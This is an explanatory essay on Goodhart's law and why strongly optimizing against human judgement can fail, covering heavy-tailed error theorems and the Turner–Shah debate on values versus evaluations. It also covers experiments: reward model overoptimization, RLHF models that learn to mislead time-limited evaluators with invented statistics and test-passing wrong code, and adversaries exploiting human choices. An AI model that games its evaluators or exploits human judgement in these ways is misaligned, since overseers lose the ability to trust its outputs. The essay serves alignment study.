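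Sedation could also count as causal Goodhart, since the staff change what the residents say without improving their lives. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related case, a drug that makes people care only about taking it, and are unsure which category such cases belong in. The category makes little difference to the argument, because either way the plan gets the highest score for a reason unrelated to its worth.

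Premise 4 relies on extremal Goodhart. If H were simply V plus noise of about the same size everywhere, the top-scoring outcome would usually be overrated, but it would still be a good bet, and nobody could do better using H alone. The argument would then be a warning to expect less. (How much worse things can get depends on how the errors are distributed.)

Unbiased estimates can still lead an agent to choose badly if they are much noisier for some actions than for others. In an example from Arbital, an agent has unbiased estimates of the value of ten actions and picks the action with the highest estimate. Five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of about 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of about 100. The highest estimate among the good actions will typically be around 12. A bad action must be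 overestimated by about 32 to look better than that, but errors of that size are common when the standard deviation is 100. At least one of the five bad actions will look best about 90% of the time, and the agent will pick it.

This supports premise 4 without assuming that people are biased in favour of strange outcomes. If nothing has kept H accurate outside ordinary outcomes, its errors there are probably larger. Some scores will be too low and others too high, and a search for high scores picks out the ones that are too high. Arbital compares this to a genie who looks for loopholes in a wish. The genie needn't be evil, or even know what the wisher meant. It finds loopholes because it looks for very high values, which are unusually common there.

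The best outcome may also score well on a cue without coming close to the maximum, while the outcome that maximizes the cue is worthless. In an example from Arbital, people train an AI to produce smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Happy people smile more than most, so a world of happy people scores well. But the AI could produce vastly more smiles by turning the available matter into microscopic smiling faces, and nobody in that world would be happy. Similarly, in the care home, the therapy gets a 9 by making residents' lives better, but only a drug gets every resident to say 10.

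That is still an illustration, and Arbital concedes that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the failure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, states the argument in a stronger form. Two standards may agree closely within a limited range, but an extreme search covers a much larger one, where the agreement breaks down. The highest possible score on one standard is then no evidence of how an outcome does on the other, so we should expect that outcome to be about as good as one picked at random. Carlsmith says that this argument isn't airtight and that it would need much more detail about when and why the agreement breaks down.

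Carlsmith also points out that the strong form puts no limit on how small the difference between two standards can be, so it seems to apply to any two people. If it held, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect bliss would each regard the other's ideal universe as close to worthless. You couldn't even trust yourself with great power after a book or a love affair had changed your values a little. He doesn't accept this, and thinks plenty of people would produce a future far better than the worthless one the argument predicts. He suggests that if the problem turns out not to be severe between humans, this may be a clue to how severe it is with AIs. The comparison with humans is a useful check on premise 4, because if small differences were always fatal, we couldn't trust anyone's judgement, including our own. The premise is more plausible when the difference between H and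 V has a definite source, such as a cue that a drug can produce directly.

Mild optimization gives little warning of this. Demski and Garrabrant note that a measure may show no problems under weak selection and then fail sharply under strong selection. If the manager compared ten plans at a time, she would usually see her residents do better, and might reasonably conclude that comparing more plans would help them further.

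### How far reasoning carries judgement

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned something close to premise 2 in reply to Dai's comparison between human values and image classifiers. He agreed with Dai about people's intuitive judgements, which he expected to be horribly wrong anywhere outside their current environments. But people can also reason explicitly and have some idea of what they do and don't know, which Shah thought should allow them to detect when they are facing an adversarial example.

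Dai answered that reasoning might eventually reach the right judgements, given enough time and discussion with friends, but that it is often wrong in the short and medium run, and perhaps only a small minority would ever get there. He also thought that reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, which are arguments that are extremely persuasive but mistaken. He granted that intuition and reasoning protect us to some extent by checking each other, since we feel confused when they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or we can be so confident in one that we ignore the other. And when we do feel confused about our values, it isn't clear what it is safe to do. Dai thought that these checks often protect us from other people, with Nazism and cults as possible exceptions, but he doubted that they would work against a much stronger optimizer.

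Shah agreed on balance, but thought the case was less clear than Dai made it sound. Explicit reasoning has generalized well to environments far from the ones our ancestors lived in, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on.

This is good evidence against premise 2 if H includes everything a person would conclude by thinking. Our ancestors gained nothing from correct beliefs about the orbits of planets, yet people have them. Whatever made reasoning work on familiar problems evidently made it work on many others.

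But the success of reasoning is easiest to see in matters of fact, where a false belief eventually leads to a failed prediction. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but doesn't correct a goal that fits familiar cases and goes wrong in others. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges will find out when one falls down, but a manager with a bad theory of what makes a good life may still get ten out of ten from her residents.

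Nobody chose modern environments for how highly people would rate them, either. Human reasoning could handle nearly every new situation that people happen to come across and still fail on the few that an optimizer selects. So Shah's evidence makes it less likely that human judgement is generally hopeless in unfamiliar situations, as Dai feared, but it is weaker evidence about how well people judge the options they would rate highest.

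In the care home, the manager would reject sedation after five minutes' thought about what it does to people. As with the drugged city, that helps only if the AI has also learned how the manager reconsiders. If it has learned only the quick rule the manager uses from day to day, then premise 2 concerns the kind of judgement that Shah also expected to fail.

### Wanting good outcomes and wanting high scores

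Premise 3 assumes that the AI treats a person's verdicts as a score and looks for whatever scores highest. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a series of essays that this is a poor way to build an AI and a poor description of how minds pursue what they value. The third essay, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, returns to a thought experiment about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can give him one of two new motives. Turner calls the son evaluation-child if she makes him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and value-child if she makes him care about working hard and behaving well.

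At first the two boys behave alike. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he builds a better model of how his mother judges things. He discovers that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans score slightly higher when they keep him near the gym teacher. If he becomes superintelligent, he may find that a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of her return a score of ten million, when her usual scores are 8 or 9. She taught him to want only high evaluations, so he isn't disobeying her. Value-child has no interest in the scribbles, because they wouldn't get any work done.

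Turner grants that value-child can overrate a plan because of an oversight or a passing mood, just as Turner himself might neglect a promising research direction because he was grumpy when he considered it. But value-child has no reason to look for such mistakes and good reason to avoid them. Similarly, an AI that cares about making diamonds can predict that a certain line of thought would trick it into approving a plan that yields no diamonds, so it will avoid that line of thought. Turner concludes that reflective agents naturally avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse, whereas an agent that aims for high evaluations seeks it out.

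Turner accepts much of the argument. An AI with faithful recovery that maximizes H is an evaluation-child with a perfect model of his mother, and Turner expects it to fail. He is fairly sure that nothing in his own brain computes a score that would be safe to maximize, even though he has values. On his account, a value is something that influences decisions in certain situations, such as a tendency to reach for sweets when hungry, rather than a quantity that anyone could maximize. So he denies premise 3 as a forecast about well-designed AIs, but agrees that an AI that fits it is dangerous.

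Shah, replying to Turner, asked how value-child comes to have the right value. His mother has to instil it, and she might instil a slightly different one, such as valuing difficult challenges that require hard work. A boy with that value would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Strong selection that is slightly off target can produce bad results whether the target is an evaluation or a value.

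Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, since someone who loves sweets would still love them after losing one small habit, such as salivating at the word "candy". Shah replied that the danger is different. During training, someone might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, believing them to be real diamonds, or reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks. The AI could then fill the universe with clear quartz without making a mistake by its own standards.

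Steven Byrnes, another researcher who commented on the essays, made a related argument. If an AI's concept of diamonds differs from its programmer's, the AI's brilliant new way of making diamonds is a loophole to the programmer. According to Byrnes, the conflict only seems to disappear because Turner's description leaves the programmer out. He also thought that Turner's real complaint was about simple evaluators that nobody ever updates and that face an enormous range of plans. Turner later attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing. He explained that he objected to agents whose main or only goal is a high evaluation, not to using evaluations to choose between plans. For example, someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun isn't trying to find the plan with the highest possible fun rating.

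Turner and Shah differ most on whether an agent with values can tell which of its verdicts are errors. Shah described an AI that values diamonds and has thought of a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It isn't sure how impure a diamond can be and still count as a diamond. With so many factories, even a saving of 0.001% is enormous, so the AI examines its concept of a diamond to see whether the cheaper product would qualify. That looks very much like searching for weak points in its own standard. Turner replied that such an agent might stumble on a misleading plan, but would want to avoid it. Shah asked what the plan would be misleading about. Without reference to the human, the only standard available is the AI's own.

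The same question arises in the care home. Suppose the manager's AI is a value-child that has come to value residents saying they are content. It will guard against being fooled about this, for instance by checking that the nurses haven't made up the answers. These checks won't lead it to reject sedation, because sedated residents really do say they are content. The AI's reflection protects the standard it has, which here is H. If the AI has instead come to value the residents' lives going well, and treats their answers as evidence of this, it will reject sedation once it understands what the drug does. But then it values V, or something close to it, and it didn't get that value by faithfully recovering the manager's rule.

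A defender of Turner replied to Shah that Turner's design still has an advantage. An AI that values diamonds only needs to be given the right motive, while an evaluation-seeking AI also needs an evaluator that it can't exploit. Shah agreed that Turner's design has one fewer requirement but didn't think this settled much. He thought both requirements are hard to meet because it is hard to evaluate an AI's plans accurately. People who could do that well enough to instil the right values during training could probably also build an evaluator good enough to withstand the AI. He called this a loose argument, and a standard good enough for training might still fail when an AI searches for its flaws.

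Turner seems to be right that motive makes a difference. An AI that cares about the residents, even imperfectly, has some reason to recheck a plan with a suspiciously high score, unlike an AI that cares only about the score. His objection also counts against the claim that premise 3 is true of every capable agent. But selection itself is still dangerous, because misjudged plans collect at the top of the scale even when no one is looking for them, as with the manager who drew a thousand plans and took the best with no wish to deceive herself.

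The remaining danger depends on how widely the AI searches. Turner said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them. Shah replied that those three are presumably not random, so we need to know how an AI would come up with its own. He thought an AI that kept to plans similar to those people had already tried would be safer for a while, but that we will eventually want very novel plans, and then the original problem returns.

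Dai pressed this point by citing humans, who already have values in Turner's sense and still invent cults and destructive ideologies, often while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and so might come across dangerous ideas just as often. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas, and said the example of religions had led him to think they were more common than he had supposed. He still thought an agent that wanted to avoid them would do much better than one that sought them out.

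The new therapy shows why the AI can't simply search less. No home has ever tried it, so an AI that considered only a handful of plans from past practice would never find it, however much it cared about the residents. To find the therapy, the AI has to consider untried plans and judge them by standards that nobody has checked on such plans.

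## When the failure is mild and when it is catastrophic

A wide search can merely disappoint people, waste its own gains, or do terrible harm, depending on how large the heuristic errors get, how common they are, and which outcomes they affect.

### Errors that only disappoint

Suppose that a person's verdict is the outcome's worth plus random noise, H = V + X. Let V and X be independent, each following the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Worth and noise are then equally likely to explain a high score, so on average each accounts for half of it:

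E[V given H = h] = h/2.

The variances of independent quantities add, so H has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of a million is about 4.9. Multiplying these by √2 gives the average winning score, and halving that gives the winner's expected worth.

| Options searched | Winning score H | Winner's expected worth V | Expected worth if the AI could select by V |
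|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score is twice the outcome's actual value, but the wider search still finds an outcome worth almost twice as much as the narrower search does. Someone who knows the formula can halve every score and won't be disappointed. Larger errors slow the improvement without reversing it. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of a million outcomes would be worth about 1.5.

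Search keeps helping because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. An outcome can score 10 with a worth V of 5 and an error X of 5, or with a worth of 0 and an error of 10. The probability density of each combination is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2), which is e⁻²⁵ for the even split and e⁻⁵⁰ for the pure error. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, so outcomes with very high scores are almost always good.

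### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Extreme values are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. Financial returns are a standard example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of worth and have sufficiently heavier tails, then in the limit of extreme selection, the selected options are worth no more on average than options picked at random.

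Suppose V is still standard normal, but the chance of an error above any large x is 1/x³. About one outcome in a thousand then has an error above 10, while only about one in 10²³ has a worth above 10. A score of 10 is now about 17,000 times as likely to come from an error of 10 and a worth of 0 as from an error of 5 and a worth of 5.

To score above 100, an outcome worth 0 needs an error above 100, which has a chance of one in 1,000,000. An outcome worth 2, which is better than about 98% of all outcomes, needs an error above 98. The chance of that is one in 941,192, only 6% higher. The outcomes that pass are therefore almost a random sample with respect to worth, and their average worth is about 0.03. With a lower threshold of 10, the average is about 0.3. Selection helps at first, but the benefit fades as the threshold rises.

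The general proof sorts the outcomes that pass a high threshold into four groups by their worth. Outcomes of ordinary worth pass only with a huge error, and the tail of the error is so flat at that size that better outcomes are barely more likely to pass than worse ones. Very bad outcomes are rare and need an even larger error. Outcomes with both a fairly large worth and a fairly large error are rarer than those with an enormous error alone. Outcomes good enough to pass with almost no error are also much rarer than enormous errors, because worth has the lighter tail. None of the four groups moves the average worth far from its value without selection. In the opposite case, where the errors have very light tails and worth has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that expected worth grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

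Heavy tails can also make further selection harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when more selection is useless and strong when it makes things worse. In one case, worth is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the density of the errors falls as a fixed power of their size. As selection increases, expected worth first rises and then drops sharply to the average without selection.

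The drop comes from a property of such power laws. If an error is at least x, it will on average exceed x by an amount proportional to x. With a power of 3.5, the average excess is two-thirds of x. Suppose we keep only outcomes that score above 10. A worthless outcome needs an error of at least 10, and its average error will be 16.7. An outcome worth 1 needs an error of only 9, so its average error will be 15 and its average score 16. Among the outcomes we keep, the worthless ones score higher on average, so raising the threshold increases their share.

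As a rough rule for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99 between score and worth, keeping less than the top 14% may already be harmful. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. However, the rule depends heavily on the distribution of worth. In an example where worth also follows a power law, harm began only when selection reached about one option in four million, not one in 256 as the rule would predict. If worth has a heavier tail than the errors, the score becomes an excellent guide to worth at the extremes.

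The word "catastrophic" in Kwa and colleagues' title is stronger than their result about selection, in which the AI does no worse than it would by choosing at random. Whether that is harmless depends on the available options. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. One is controlled by a random neural network and simply falls over. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random reward function, and it may rearrange the world into something that looks nothing like ours. Choosing at random from a care home's past practice would probably result in routine care, but choosing at random from everything a very capable AI could bring about might leave nobody alive.

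Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes does worse than one acting blindly. To prevent this, its designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. Faithful recovery doesn't automatically supply the missing information, because an AI that learns about V only through a person's verdicts can't learn more about V than those verdicts contain.

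The theorem fits human heuristics imperfectly, though, because it assumes that, given the designer's preferences, the goal carries no further information about the environment. The rule that full cafés serve decent food carries such information, since people learned it by eating in cafés. So heuristics may hold up better than the theorem suggests, at least where the environment still resembles the one in which people learned them.

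### When the largest errors fall on bad outcomes

Most results about tails assume that the error is independent of the outcome's worth. Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much these results depend on that assumption. Worth is standard normal, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, an outcome with score h has an expected worth of h/5, which grows without limit. The example then removes all error from outcomes worth more than 1 or less than −1, so that the person misjudges only those in between.

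This better judgement of excellent outcomes makes a wide search much less useful, because it puts a ceiling on what the search can achieve. An outcome that scores 10 on its merits is many orders of magnitude rarer than a middling outcome with a large error, so middling outcomes get most of the highest scores. As the search widens, the winner's expected worth approaches 1 instead of growing. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because the best of the middling outcomes need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

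El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which expected worth falls without limit as the threshold rises. Worth is never above 0, and an outcome of worth g is e^g times as common as one of worth 0. The errors have the same mean, zero, and the same variance at every level of worth, so checking only the mean and variance would reveal no problem. But the errors have heavier tails for worse outcomes. The chance of an error above x shrinks roughly as 1/x⁴ for outcomes worth 0, as 1/x³·⁵ for outcomes worth −1, and almost as slowly as 1/x³ for extremely bad ones. At a high enough threshold, the heavier tail outweighs the rarity of bad outcomes.

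But the decline is very slow. By a rough calculation, the typical winner is worth about 1 − √(ln x), where x is the size of its error. With an error of a million, that is about −2.7, compared with an average of −1 without selection. So the theorem proves that harmless-looking errors can lead to unlimited loss, but not that a search of realistic size would lose much.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases in which worth and error depend on each other. In the first, the two are jointly normal and worth varies more than error. Expected worth then keeps rising with the score, whatever the correlation between worth and error. They call this case benign because worth still grows even though it becomes uncorrelated with the score among the top outcomes. The result is less reassuring than it sounds because joint normality means that a single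 straight line relates the score to expected worth everywhere, so a rule that works on ordinary outcomes must also work on extreme ones. Premise 2 of the argument was that nothing guarantees this.

In the second case, worth is never negative and averages 1, and large errors happen almost only to outcomes that are nearly worthless. With one choice of the constants, an outcome worth 0.01 has a 37% chance of an error above 10, while for an outcome worth 1 the chance is e⁻⁹⁹. Among outcomes that score above m, expected worth is about 1/m² when m is large. At m = 10 it is about 0.01, close to the worst possible value. Lighter tails make the failure worse here. If the error's tail shrinks as 1/x⁴ instead of 1/x², expected worth falls as 1/m⁴, because only outcomes even closer to worthless can have errors that large. This is the reverse of the independent case, so we can't judge how dangerous a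 search is from the tail of the errors alone.

### What the criteria leave out

A rule of thumb, and any faithful copy of it, may also leave out something the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this without random errors. In the model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, and all of them draw on shared resources. The AI's goal includes only some of these attributes.

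If the AI's optimization settles down to a final state, every attribute left out of the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached a final state. In one illustration, a recommender system divides a user's limited attention among advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If its goal covers only two of the four, overall value first rises and then falls, whichever two the designers choose.

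The size of the loss depends on how low the neglected attributes can go. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, the available resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and worth is x + y. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The world's worth is then about 4.25, which is a loss if it began with 3 of each attribute (worth 6) but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each (worth 4).

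Now suppose that beauty could fall to −10. The AI's score doesn't include beauty, so the AI would push it there to free a few more resources. Happiness would rise from 4.25 to 4.32, but the world's worth would fall to about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or very bad. Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because it doesn't show that anything gets worse in a world where the attributes can't fall far, as in the example that began with 2 of each. Neth also considers it too strong, because it rules out any measure of worth that has a lowest possible value, and optimization can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

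He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute that the goal leaves out is above its minimum today and every achievable world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimization that runs to completion leaves people worse off than if the AI had done nothing. This seems a better account of the danger, and it requires only that we can rank worlds, not measure their worth. In the care home, the condition means that no amount of reported contentment would make up for residents never again recognizing their children. Most people would agree, but that is a judgement about values and can't be derived from the mathematics.

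The model also assumes that more of any attribute always uses up resources. This may be too pessimistic at first, when a new therapy, for example, could make residents happier and healthier while costing less. A capable AI would presumably use such opportunities early, and the model applies to the choices that remain afterwards. It doesn't specify how soon that point arrives, and Neth says the results concern the long run.

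People could also revise the AI's goal over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can bring steady improvement if the AI wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision, and always works on the attributes that matter most at the time. Neth replies that anyone who could identify those attributes would hardly need a simplified goal. He prefers to let the AI optimize until things start getting worse and then stop it, though he admits that this point is hard to notice. It would be especially hard for a manager who judges by what residents say, because her figures would improve as sedation spread.

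### Errors that repeat

Heuristic error is a fixed function of the outcome, whereas in the models with random noise a verdict could be too high by luck. If the manager sees the same sedated ward tomorrow, she will give it the same 10. Chance enters only through which outcomes the search finds. The "tail" of the error therefore depends on how many of the options she overrates and by how much, so a new drug can change it even if her way of judging stays the same.

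Independence is also hard to believe, because large errors usually have causes. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may still misjudge one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. The manipulation produces the high rating and also makes it likely that the proposal is bad. In the care home example, the same drug makes one plan the worst and gives it the largest error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a failure of this kind without any noise in the scores. In the simulation, a system recommends content, and after each item the user says whether she wants more or less of some quality. Her taste drifts towards what she has already seen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 versions of the system using a test based on her correct original taste but too low an estimate of how easily it drifts. Across the versions, test scores and her real satisfaction had a correlation of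 0.8. The version with the highest test score got 61,099 on the test but 986 for real satisfaction, while the highest real satisfaction score was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they don't present it as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that a single mistaken assumption, applied consistently, is enough to cause this kind of failure.

A scale with a maximum doesn't prevent this. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the kind of failure they describe, and the manager can't give more than 10. But if scores stay within a narrow range while worth can fall a long way, the large errors come from very bad outcomes that still score well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that the harm may then depend less on the chosen measure than on whether worth has a heavier tail on its bad side than on its good side. The care home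 fits this pattern well, because 100 of the 110 points of error for sedation come from its worth of −100.

An imperfect score is safe to maximize when no option is both bad and highly rated. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out rows of bricks, and an AI trained to maximize the score learns to play very well. The score is an imperfect measure of what people want because bricks further back earn more points, so the AI goes for them even when a person would rather finish the round quickly. But nothing else it can do in the game is much worse. Small domains aren't always this safe. Kwa and colleagues mention that an AI trained on a racing game got a high score without completing the course.

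Outside a game, it is much harder to know what the options include. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the conditions for a better result are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish the first claim, because they show what follows from each kind of error but not which kind is common. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models, which are learned models of how people rate text, were mostly consistent with light tails. However, they measured scores, not errors, and they think that errors in practice probably depend on worth.

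The second claim has better support. If the manager checks 1,000 randomly chosen past cases against their real worth and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that her rule fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000. A search through a million similar options could still turn up nearly 3,000 failures, and her check doesn't cover options of a new kind. Maier and colleagues conclude that there must be a limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI. That conclusion also depends on how bad the failures would be, which a count of past mistakes doesn't measure.

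### What to ask about a particular search

- **How bad can a top-scoring option be?** If the worst of them is merely mediocre, the failure will be mild however often it happens. This matters more than the average size of the errors.
- **Which outcomes does the person overrate most?** Large errors on good outcomes do little harm. The danger is a common cause, such as a drug or a manipulative argument, that raises the score and lowers the worth.
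- **Are huge errors more common than huge successes?** If errors are independent of worth, this decides whether a wider search keeps helping or ends up no better than a random choice.
- **What would the AI give up for a slightly higher score?** An attribute that the criteria ignore is at risk whenever it competes with one they reward, and the loss can be as large as the distance it has left to fall.
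- **How does the size of the search compare with the evidence for the rule?** A rule that people have checked on a thousand cases may be good enough for choosing among ten similar plans, but not among a million.

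## What happens when human judgement is optimized against

To measure how much human heuristics err under optimization, researchers need human judges, a process that selects for those judges' approval, and a way to know the right answer without asking them. This is expensive, and one of the best-known results on the subject comes from a study without human judges.

### A model in the person's place

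Companies usually train language models on human feedback through a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Researchers had often noticed that training too hard against a reward model makes the answers worse, but measuring the effect carefully would have taken a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" models on these comparisons. Then they selected answers by their proxy scores and measured how the gold scores changed.

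The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would have written anyway, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the gold score starts to fall. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values). The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers gives a lower score, and at about 200 billion the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with the formula d(α − β log d).

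This result doesn't test the argument about wide searches, though it looks like what that argument predicts. The gold model supplies both the verdicts and the standard of worth, so H equals V by construction and heuristic error is zero for every answer. All of the damage therefore comes from learning error. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would have picked the answers with the highest gold scores, and the curve could never have turned down. Larger proxies and more data did reduce the damage.

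Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture the gap between what raters choose and what people intend. They list this gap as a separate problem and cite Mindermann and Armstrong on its more philosophical side.

The experiment shows that a small neural network can form its standards on ordinary answers and fail on extreme ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to this kind of failure, extremal Goodhart. We could call the gold score V and the proxy H, but the experiment still wouldn't show whether people's judgement fails in the same way.

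### Raters against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with real human evaluators. It distinguishes three quantities that correspond closely to V, H and Ĥ: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator thinks it is, and the score that training uses to approximate the evaluator's judgement.

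Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. The researchers trained a small language model for each task and had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students of computing or electronics who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

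Training made people approve of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly any more often correct.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
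| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows how often real people endorsed something false, which is a direct measure of heuristic error. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by chance.

Learning error was also present, because the training score only approximated the evaluators' judgements. It may partly explain why the outputs failed to improve, but it can't explain why people approved more of the wrong ones. In a pilot study for the programming task, the evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. That score correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that also passed the tests the evaluators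 made up on the spot, which it had never seen. The evaluators therefore shared the weakness that the model had learned to exploit in the training score.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on testing, and the model had learned to pass the tests they were likely to try. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it failed the first test an evaluator tried. On the reading task, the trained model invented better statistics and stopped contradicting itself partway through an argument, so its arguments had the consistency and apparent supporting evidence that are usually signs of a good argument.

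Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection technique that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work it had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but on their model it did little better than guessing. This fits Arbital's genie, which finds loopholes without meaning any harm, though a detector can fail for many reasons.

In this experiment V is close to a considered verdict. The right answers on the reading task came from people, and the evaluators might well have found them if given an afternoon. So the result shows that hurried judgement fails under selection, but leaves open how well careful judgement would do. Correctness stayed about the same, so the training was wasted effort and gave people false confidence in the results. This failure is mild compared with the later part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where quality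 falls.

### Learning how people choose, then using it against them

An AI that recovers someone's heuristics more accurately should also be better at finding where those heuristics fail. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) came closest to testing this directly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network on records of ordinary play to predict people's choices in a simple game. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated player towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people who had supplied none of the training data.

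In one game, the player chooses 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right, and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decides which squares will give a reward. Its goal is to make the player favour one side, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each, so it can't make the other side worthless. Without its influence, people should have chosen each side half the time on average. The 157 people who faced it chose the target side 70% of the time.

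The adversary's main strategy was to place rewards on the unwanted side when the player was about to choose the favoured side, so the player never saw them. It also began with a run of rewards on the favoured side, then rewarded it only occasionally once the habit had formed. Some simulated players tended to return to the favoured side after an unrewarded try on the other, so the adversary placed a reward on the unwanted side just after they left it.

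Sticking with the option that has been rewarded is a sensible rule when rewards don't depend on what you are about to choose. The adversary made them depend on it, which is a change in regime of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The game looked the same, but players' past experience was no longer a fair sample of the rewards to expect.

The experiment also roughly shows how much learning error mattered. The adversary achieved 76.4% against the simulated player, so real people moved about three-quarters as far from an even split as the model predicted. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of people. When they trained an adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data, it achieved only 58.1% against the simulated player. In this experiment, at least, learning a better model of people made their weakness easier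 to exploit.

The two other games produced smaller or less clear-cut effects. In one, people completed 350 trials in which they pressed a key for a common symbol and held back for a rare one. The adversary could change the order of the symbols but not how many of each appeared, and it couldn't see how anyone responded. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. These errors are lapses of attention more than mistaken evaluations, but nobody disputes what counts as one.

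The third was an investment game of ten rounds. A person starts each round with 20 units of money and can pass any amount to a partner. The experimenters triple it, and the partner can return any amount. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the partner repaid generously in the early rounds, cut back once people trusted it, and repaid nothing at the end. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap, so a good model of how people choose can evidently be used to help them as well as to exploit them.

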